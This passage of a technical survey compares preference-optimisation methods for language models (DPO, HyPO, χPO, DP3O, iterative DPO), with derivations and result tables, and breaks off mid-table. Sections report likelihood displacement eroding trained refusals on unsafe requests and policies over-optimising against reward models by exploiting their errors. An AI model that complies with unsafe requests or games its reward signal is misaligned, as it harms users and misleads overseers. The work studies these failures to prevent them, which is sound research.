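Song and colleagues also propose a hybrid method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation). It trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss, but at each update the policy also generates new responses, which serve only to estimate the KL penalty. Nobody has to judge these responses, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor new labels. In the three-response example, it would favour the first policy over the second. It wouldn't keep C at exactly 0.10, though, because if A must be 89 times as likely as B, the KL divergence is lowest when C has a probability of about 0.17.

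They compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of small open models, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These are averages over three runs. The result for the larger model is more convincing, because the smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs. In a longer test with five passes through the data, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did.

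But HyPO's win rates remained below those that other researchers reported for PPO on the same task. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory doesn't explain the whole advantage of online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better to new responses. HyPO also loses DPO's largest reduction in compute, because it has to generate responses at every update. This takes little compute for summaries of at most 53 tokens, but would take a lot for responses of several thousand.

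### When the preferred response becomes less likely

In the second policy of the three-response example, A is far less likely than it was before training, even though it won every comparison. The same thing happened in Tang and colleagues' runs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. The lost probability has to go to other responses. This is harmless if those responses are equally good, but they may have the opposite meaning.

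Razin and colleagues studied it in the simplest possible setting, training small open models with DPO on one prompt per run. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected answers were one word each. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words of different meaning that gained |
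|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |

In the first row, the probability went to other spellings of the same answer, such as lowercase "yes". In the other rows, where the two answers had similar meanings, much of it went to words with a different meaning.

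A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the model represents each word by a single number for how negative it is, with 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the model's internal state in the direction of their difference, $1-2=-1$. Each word's score then changes by its number times −1, so "No" falls by 1, "Never" falls by 2 and "Yes" rises by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has gained on both. Real models represent each word by a vector of thousands of numbers, and Razin and colleagues prove a version of the same result for them. The more the two answers have in common, the more training on their difference can raise the score of some other answer.

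However, a fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a fault. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so these responses resemble text the reference would write. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the average log-ratio of these responses is then roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which starts at zero and falls when the policy moves away from the reference. In their experiments, moderate falls accompanied better summaries, and only larger falls accompanied worse ones. But Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models without this fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

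### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Displacement is more serious when the unseen responses are dangerous. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to make them refuse more. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two responses from the model and used a separate model to label each as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over other responses and used a reward model to break ties.

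Training instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rate fell by similar amounts on prompts that Razin and colleagues held back for testing.

The models already refused so often that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO then trained the models to favour one refusal over another, much like favouring "No" over "Never", and some of the probability shifted to compliant answers. Razin and colleagues found the same problem when they trained only on pairs of compliant answers.

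These pairs came from the model itself, as Tang and colleagues' results would seem to recommend for offline training, but two samples from the same model are often very similar, which makes displacement more likely. Online training would probably correct the error, because a compliant answer would soon appear among the new samples and be ranked below a refusal. With a fixed dataset, no new comparisons are added for answers that become common only during training.

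Razin and colleagues propose filtering the data before training. Their CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity) measures how similar two responses look to the model. If $H_w$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

Computing the score for a whole dataset takes one pass of the model over the data and no training. To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, with scores that differed between groups. The preferred responses became more probable in the groups with the lowest scores, but fell further in probability as scores increased across the other groups. The number of edits separating the two responses in a pair didn't predict these changes.

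When the refusal data was filtered to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response also prevented the drop, but increased refusals by less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. In a dataset where most pairs consist of two refusals, few pairs may be worth training on. However, DPO has improved models on many general tasks without any filter, so displacement may be harmless in much ordinary use.

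### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation in standard RLHF by using a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, as Tang and colleagues later did. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it might seem immune to over-optimisation.

Rafailov, the first author of the original DPO paper, and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, the same pattern that Tang and colleagues found.

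Performance often declined early in training. Runs with a weak penalty did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as the policy moved further from the reference. The decline began before the policy had trained on most of the pairs even once, so repeated training on the same pairs can't explain it.

The smallest model moved furthest from the reference, and its performance declined almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two methods, which fits its finite target for the log-ratio, and it showed little or no over-optimisation at 6.9 billion parameters. Although DPO often makes responses longer, a length penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation. It changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but performance still peaked and then fell.

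The statistics that training already produces don't show when the win rate peaks. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was a good guide to the win rate, and Tang and colleagues had also found the accuracy uninformative. A developer who wants to stop DPO at the peak therefore has to generate responses at several points in training and have someone judge them. This requires some sampling, though far less than online training does.

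Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to many policies having the same loss. To test this, they fine-tuned a small network on a short sequence of actions, then trained it on a single comparison between that sequence, marked as preferred, and another short one. With all three losses, probability moved from the sequences in the data to sequences that were not in it. They suggest that the same happens in language models, where it's much harder to observe because there are too many possible responses to list.

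### Penalising departure more strongly

The KL penalty in the original objective may be too weak. It grows only with the logarithm of the ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so a response that becomes 1,000 times as likely has a log-ratio of only 6.9. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of $z$ itself. In the three-response example, that average is 1.86 for the first policy and 9.82 for the second.

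The chi-squared divergence also limits how misleading the learned reward can be. If the reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses, its average error on another policy's responses grows at most with the square root of that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. The penalty increases with the same divergence, so it is larger for policies whose reward estimates are less trustworthy.

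Repeating DPO's derivation with both penalties gives chi-squared preference optimisation, or χPO. It replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z+\log z$ and limits how much the difference between two responses can count. The two example policies now have losses of 0.422 and 0.493, so the first is preferred without any sampling. Lowering the loss by suppressing both stored responses is harder but still possible, since the second policy could match the first's loss by making B about seven times rarer still.

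The difference is clearest when the learned reward is wrong. In an example by Huang and colleagues, the reference policy gives a safe response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two other responses are very rare, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. All remaining responses have a reward of 0. Suppose that each rare response has a probability of 0.005 and that the dataset contains 100 pairs. There is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears, and the learner can then only guess which one is good. If it guesses wrongly, the DPO policy with $\beta=0.05$ gives the bad rare response 99.5% of the time. The χPO policy with the same $\beta$ gives it about 5% of the time and otherwise nearly always gives the safe response. DPO can avoid this failure with a larger $\beta$, but it then also learns less when the learned reward is right.

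Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi^*$. With a suitable $\beta$, the difference in true reward is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{n}},\qquad C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs. What matters is how well the data cover $\pi^*$, the policy we want to match, while guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy it might choose. A good policy whose responses are common in the data is therefore within reach, even if other responses are rare. But χPO still can't find an excellent response that the data hardly contain.

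The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the stored responses come from the reference policy, and that the network can represent the ideal policy. Gopalan and colleagues showed how much trouble DPO can have when the last assumption fails. The constant also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best $\beta$ depends on coverage, which the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular.

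They also prove that adding a supervised loss to DPO, as Razin and colleagues did, doesn't give the same guarantee in general, though it can still help in practice. In the three-response example, the supervised loss on A is 0.12 for the first policy and 4.72 for the second, so it easily distinguishes them.

The experiments with χPO are much more limited than the theory. Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries and had GPT-4o judge the results against a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

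| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings, in the first row, χPO and DPO did not differ significantly. χPO did far better than DPO when training lasted too long or the penalty was too weak. Part of this advantage is expected, because the same $\beta$ gives χPO a stronger penalty overall. These results give a developer who can tune DPO carefully little reason to switch, but χPO would be a safer choice for someone who can do only one training run.

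### Whether on-policy training forgets less

A policy that moves far from its starting point may also lose abilities unrelated to the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty.

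Because training settings affect how much a model forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, then compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and forgetting. As models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. On mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on those benchmarks.

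The amount of forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task. A detailed test used a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so "0" and "8" were also correct for a picture of a 4. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about an earlier task, recognising items of clothing. In the language models, it explained 71%.

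On-policy training tends to keep this divergence small because the model can learn only from answers it already gives reasonably often. If the model usually calls a 4 either "4" or "8", reinforcement learning makes those answers more likely. A supervised dataset might instead label every even digit "0", which would require a much larger change.

A fixed dataset can preserve old abilities as well as sampling during training does, if it contains the right answers. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change a small network least, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results. However, finding the right answers may itself require sampling from the model.

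The implications for DPO are less clear because the main experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. DPO also learns from rejected responses, and other researchers had suggested that such negative examples explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues compared on-policy and offline methods, with and without negative examples. The on-policy methods preserved more of what the model knew, whether or not they used negative examples. DPO is an offline method that uses negative examples, so this result counts against it, but it is much weaker evidence than the main comparison.

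Song and colleagues report only small losses on benchmarks for DPO itself. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.9% to 73.6% with DPO and to 73.8% with HyPO. Its average over five benchmarks rose slightly with both. However, its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but only to 8.09 with HyPO. They trained only the last four layers to save compute, which probably limited forgetting.

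## What is lost by doing without a separate reward model

Training a reward model first tends to give better policies than DPO, even though the extra step adds no information about what people want when both methods use the same comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

The puzzle rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. If a reward model learns from 90,000 human comparisons and then labels a million new pairs, those labels still reflect only 90,000 human judgements.

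According to Swamy and colleagues, two standard arguments for online learning don't apply well to language models. The first is that a learner can practise recovering from its own mistakes, as a robot does, but a language model can't delete a word it has already written. The second is that a reward function can be much simpler than a policy, but developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy.

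### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes give the same policy under ideal conditions. Leaving the reference policy aside, DPO scores a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies that a network can represent, the set of scoring functions available to DPO is

$$\mathcal{R}(\Pi)=\Big\{\,r_\pi(x,y)=\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;:\;\pi\in\Pi\,\Big\}$$

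If the reward model can express exactly these functions, fitting a policy directly to the comparisons gives the same result as fitting a reward model and then finding the policy that maximises average reward plus entropy. Entropy measures how varied the policy's responses are.

Both routes begin by minimising the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function, $\log\hat\pi$. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy gives each response a probability proportional to $\exp(r)$. When $r=\log\hat\pi$, that policy is $\hat\pi$, so both routes give the same policy. For example, if 73.1% of labellers prefer answer A about the wine stain, the direct route gives A a probability of 0.731. The reward model scores A at $\log 0.731=-0.313$ and B at −1.313, and the best policy for those scores also gives A a probability of 0.731.

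The theorem assumes perfect optimisation and matching sets of functions. A second version, which includes the reference policy and the KL penalty, also assumes that the network can represent the policies that best fit the comparisons, out of all possible policies.

Neither version requires good coverage, which seems to contradict Song and colleagues' result that DPO needs more coverage than RLHF. But when the comparisons leave many policies tied, the theorem shows only that both routes share the same set of optima, so training may still reach different ones. Song and colleagues also assume that only the reward model has bounded scores, so the two sets of functions differ in their setting.

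### The same comparisons and the same loss

To see where the theorem fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both routes. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, with one extra layer, and learned from the same 92,900 comparisons. For the online route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones. The win rates below come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, averaged over three runs.

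| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both policy sizes when the two methods started from the same supervised model and took the same number of updates. The reward model also improved the smaller offline DPO policy by nearly 10 points, while a second pass through the stored pairs added only 2.5.

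This experiment was online only in a loose sense. To save compute, Swamy and colleagues sampled all the responses once, from the starting policy. The improvement therefore didn't depend on sampling new responses during training. It could have come from using the policy's own responses, from the reward model's labels, or from both.

### Other explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues argue that several other explanations are incomplete, including the explanation that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference. They point out that Song and colleagues' HyPO corrects for this but still did worse than full online training, and that SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference policy. In their own experiment, both routes used the same form of regularisation.

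Another possibility is that extra samples make the optimisation easier even if they add no information, just as filling in some squares of a Sudoku makes the rest easier to solve even though the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by having the policy generate summaries for additional posts, but the win rate barely changed.

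Reward models might also do better because they can learn from more varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, with responses only from the supervised model and labels from GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy. But online DPO from the supervised model now only roughly matched offline DPO, so the reward model's labels brought no clear advantage in the first round, when both methods trained on the supervised model's responses. This suggests that some of the 6-point gap in the main experiment came from the source of the responses, although the labels had changed too.

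Their argument against Tang and colleagues' explanation, that on-policy responses are valuable in themselves, is purely theoretical. Given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling from it, but nobody can do this for a real language model. The information argument also doesn't rule out that a policy learns more easily from its own responses.

### Implicit rewards on new responses

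A reward model may also judge unfamiliar responses better than a DPO policy does. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than a standard reward model to responses unlike the training data. According to Shi and colleagues, Razin and colleagues later found that DPO learned the reward less well in experiments with Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on the UltraFeedback and RewardMATH datasets.

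The difference may come from how each model computes its score. The implicit reward adds up a term for every token, so rewording an answer can change its score even if the meaning stays the same. A separate reward model calculates one score from its internal representation of the whole answer.

Swamy and colleagues point out that DPO differs from a standard reward model in two ways, because it scores responses by their token log-probabilities and also includes a reference policy. To separate the two, they added a third model that uses token log-probabilities without a reference. On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, the standard reward model did best, the third model came next and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The order was the same when each model chose the best of up to 25 new summaries, and the differences became clear as the number of summaries grew.

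The implicit reward was already worse on familiar data, so poor generalisation alone can't explain the gap. Training settings may explain part of it. The standard reward model was trained with ten times the learning rate of the other two and half the batch size, so it also took twice as many steps. Swamy and colleagues chose the low rate because it gave much better DPO policies, but the best rate for writing summaries may not be the best for ranking them.

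### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that judging a response is often easier to learn than producing one. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, takes much less skill than solving one. If good summaries follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. DPO instead learns the policy directly from the comparisons, choosing among all the policies the network can represent, including many that aren't optimal for any simple rule.

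The explanation assumes that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. Researchers have often observed this but disagree about the cause. If the assumption holds, the reward model will be easier to train than the policy even when the two are the same size.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write out what makes the policy more complicated. A reward model has to predict the reward $r^*$ of a complete response. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so it must learn how good the likely continuations are. For every token except the last, the value it has to learn is

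$$q^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{\le t})}\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^*(s\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $s$ is the next token. For the last token, $q^*$ is simply the reward.

Suppose an answer about the wine stain earns a reward of 1 if it contains a method that works and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gives such a method 90% of the time if the answer opens with "First", but only 10% of the time if it opens with "Tannins". The reward doesn't depend on the opening word, but with $\beta=0.5$, the value of "First" is 0.95 and the value of "Tannins" is 0.25, so the optimal policy raises the odds of "First" over "Tannins" by a factor of about 4. To learn this from comparisons, DPO has to learn how often the reference policy gives a working method after each opening, as well as what people want.

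Comparing reward models of different sizes provides some evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, and a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 6.9 billion. A larger reward model didn't noticeably help a 1.4-billion-parameter policy either, but a larger policy wrote better summaries.

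One difficulty with this explanation is that the policies that rank stored pairs most accurately don't generate the best text, as Tang and colleagues found. It therefore isn't clear that a policy has to learn to write well in general before it can fit a limited set of comparisons.

### Tasks where judging isn't easier

If the explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways, using the 1.4-billion-parameter model and a round of online DPO that started from the offline DPO policy.

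In the first experiment, the summaries were only two words long, so that the policy had almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and the online round raised it by 1.3 points to 23.2%, compared with a gain of 9.6 points on ordinary summaries.

The second test made the reward harder to learn. The score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written summary that the model isn't given. A reward model would need the hidden summary to predict this score accurately, and a policy that had the summary could simply write it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, the online round lowered this to 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358.

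Both results match the prediction but have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than ordinary ones, so the stored pairs probably cover them better, which would also reduce the benefit of sampling. And if the reward model couldn't learn ROUGE-L, its labels would have been poor, and no theory of the gap predicts much benefit from poor labels.

The explanation also predicts that the gap will eventually close as the number of human comparisons grows, because enough data would determine the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues tried increasing fractions of their dataset, but the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. (This is larger than the gap in the table above, which comes from the later version of the paper.) They suggest that summarisation would need far more data to close the gap.

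### How much of the gain comes from sampling

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tried to keep the benefit of a reward model without generating new responses. They used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. A "golden" reward model based on Mistral-7B replaced human labellers and was also used to evaluate the results.

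They first compared DPO with DPO in rounds. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote eight responses to each of a third of the prompts, and a reward model trained on the stored pairs picked the best and worst. DPO in rounds did better than plain DPO at both sizes. The separate reward model, which they call an explicit preference model, also predicted the golden model's preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses.

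In another test, they assigned labels at random. After three passes through the data, DPO had almost memorised the labels, but the explicit model did no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the output layer, which in the smaller model has about 2,000 parameters in the explicit version and about 103 million in the implicit one. If they are right, the two models don't express the same functions, and the main condition of Swamy and colleagues' theorem fails. But the test shows only how readily each model memorises noise in three passes, and the explicit model might also do so with longer training.

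Their offline method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation), first trains an explicit model on the stored pairs. It then replaces DPO's all-or-nothing labels with a mixture of the original label and the explicit model's predicted probability $\hat p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[q\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)+(1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\big],\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

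If the explicit reward model gives the chosen answer an 80% chance of winning and $\alpha=0.5$, the target $q$ is 0.9. Training then moves the implicit reward gap toward $\log 9$, or about 2.2, even if the pair's only label favours the chosen answer. DPO, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$, would keep widening the gap.

For the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, the table gives the average of two win rates, one against the supervised model and one against the preferred responses in the dataset.

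| Responses | Without a separate reward model | With a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 63.3% (DPO) | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| New, in three rounds | 66.8% | 72.7% with ordinary labels, 74.3% with DP3O's |

DP3O trained in about 42% less time than DPO run in rounds (1.55 hours instead of 2.67), and Zhang and colleagues report that the two perform comparably. But in this experiment DP3O closed only half of the gap, 4.7 of 9.4 points. They also describe the two methods as comparable in a separate test with Mistral-7B, where DP3O took about half as long.

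We can use the table to estimate how much of the gap is due to sampling. Without a separate reward model, sampling in rounds raises DPO's win rate by 3.5 points, and adding the reward model raises it by another 5.9. If we instead add the reward model first, moving from DPO to DP3O adds 4.7 points, and then moving to ordinary DPO in rounds adds another 4.7. So sampling accounts for between 37% and 50% of the gap, and the reward model for the rest. The second calculation is less clean because DP3O uses probabilities as labels and ordinary DPO in rounds doesn't.

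The probabilities alone don't explain DP3O's advantage. Two older methods that soften every label by the same amount scored 54.7% and 58.3%, both below DPO. DP3O also did worse when its probabilities came from an implicit reward model instead of the explicit one.

But the experiment may overstate the value of a separate reward model. The golden model that supplied the labels had the same form as the explicit model, with one score per response and Bradley-Terry probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also say they used the same learning rate throughout, but their appendix lists a rate for the explicit model ten times that for the policies. The gains were smaller on general chat benchmarks, where the judge was independent. DP3O raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B, and it matched DPO on MT-Bench.

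### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

Which method performs better also depends on what each network can represent. Shi and colleagues analyse this assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measure each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy network can express the optimal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | RLHF and DPO are equal |
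| yes | no | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| no | yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| no | no | either can win; if both networks express the same functions, RLHF and DPO are equal, and online DPO can beat both |

In this analysis, online DPO can improve without a separate reward model because it receives true preferences for its new responses, as it would if people labelled them during training.

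Gopalan and colleagues' example of the policy with a single parameter belongs in the second row. The third row may apply when developers use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But when the two are the same size, Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be the weaker part more often, because it has to learn the more complicated function.

They tested these cases with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, online DPO did better. With both weakened, online DPO again did better, probably because this reward model was the more limited of the two.

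Even if both networks are large enough, DPO may need more comparisons. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token responses, in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error of the learned reward is

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{k\log d}{n}\Big)\ \text{for the reward model},\qquad \Omega\Big(\frac{d}{n}\Big)\ \text{for DPO}$$

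With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons as the reward model, ignoring constants. DPO doesn't benefit from most features being irrelevant to the reward, because the value of the first token also depends on what the reference policy is likely to generate next, which can involve all of the features.

This advantage requires searching for the best small set of features, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Shi and colleagues also analyse a computationally efficient method, with an error bound of $\tilde O(\sqrt{k\log d/n})$. But the lower bound on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least around $d^2$, and with that much data the efficient method's bound is no better than DPO's. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an ordinary reward model needs less data than DPO, although their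 experiments suggest it does. When they trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, the reward model had an advantage over DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model also makes mistakes on new responses, and a policy trained against it learns to exploit them. Suppose eight responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response is then overrated by 1.4 on average, or by 2.0 if there are 25 responses. Sampling more responses increases the chance of finding a good one, but also the chance of picking one that the reward model overrates.

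Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the training labels to measure how much damage a bad reward model can do. The average win rate in the table is the same as before.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O | DPO in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO in rounds still beat offline DPO but did worse than DP3O. With 45% flipped, DPO in rounds made the policy much worse than the supervised model, winning only 16.8% of comparisons against it, and the average win rate fell in every round. Offline DPO still won 52.1% of its comparisons with the supervised model. Both DP3O and DPO in rounds relied on a reward model trained on noisy labels. DP3O used the reward model's probabilities, which can reflect uncertainty, and applied them only to stored pairs, whereas DPO in rounds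 treated the reward model's choices as certain and trained on the responses that model rated highest and lowest.

Few real datasets are as noisy as the last row, but a reward model can fail in the same way if it learned from responses unlike the policy's, as the small judge did in Afzali and colleagues' experiment. Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem, since Rafailov and colleagues found over-optimisation in DPO too. A separate reward model at least lets developers check for errors before they train the policy, by comparing its choices with people's on a sample of new responses. With DPO, they can only do this after training has begun, because the implicit reward comes from the policy itself.

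## Refreshing the responses in rounds

A developer who has a reward model can keep DPO's simple loss and still train on new responses by generating them in rounds. In the most careful comparison so far, this gave nearly all the benefit of fully online training for mathematics and most of it for chat.

### The loop

A round of iterative DPO goes like this:

1. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt.
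2. A reward model, or another language model acting as a judge, scores them.
3. The responses with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

With a verifiable reward, many responses tie because each is either right or wrong. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) picked one correct and one incorrect response at random per prompt, skipping prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect.

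In the usual iterative version, a round covers the whole dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues instead make the length of a round adjustable. They set it to $s$ updates, after which the system copies the new weights to the program that generates responses. Their mathematics training set has about 257,000 problems and each update uses 64, so a round over the whole set would take about 4,000 updates, and its last pairs would come from a policy 4,000 updates old. With $s=100$, the pairs come from a policy that is about 50 updates old on average. With $s=1$, every pair comes from the current policy, which makes the method online DPO.

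At that point DPO closely resembles a policy gradient. Suppose the policy writes two answers to a problem, a correct one $y_w$ with a reward of 1 and a wrong one $y_l$ with a reward of 0. Subtracting the mean reward gives advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, so a GRPO-style update follows the direction $\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)$. DPO follows the same direction but multiplies the update by the weight $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$, which shrinks it once the policy favours the correct answer much more strongly than the reference policy does.

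### One judge, five intervals

Unlike many earlier comparisons, Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments used the same source of rewards in every run. They started each run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they refreshed the model that generated the responses, from never (offline) to every update.

The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and an open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to score the responses. For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known one. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106 as judge, the score on Arena-Hard (a set of difficult user requests) with GPT-4o as judge, and accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

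| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 | NuminaMath test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 | 36.4 |
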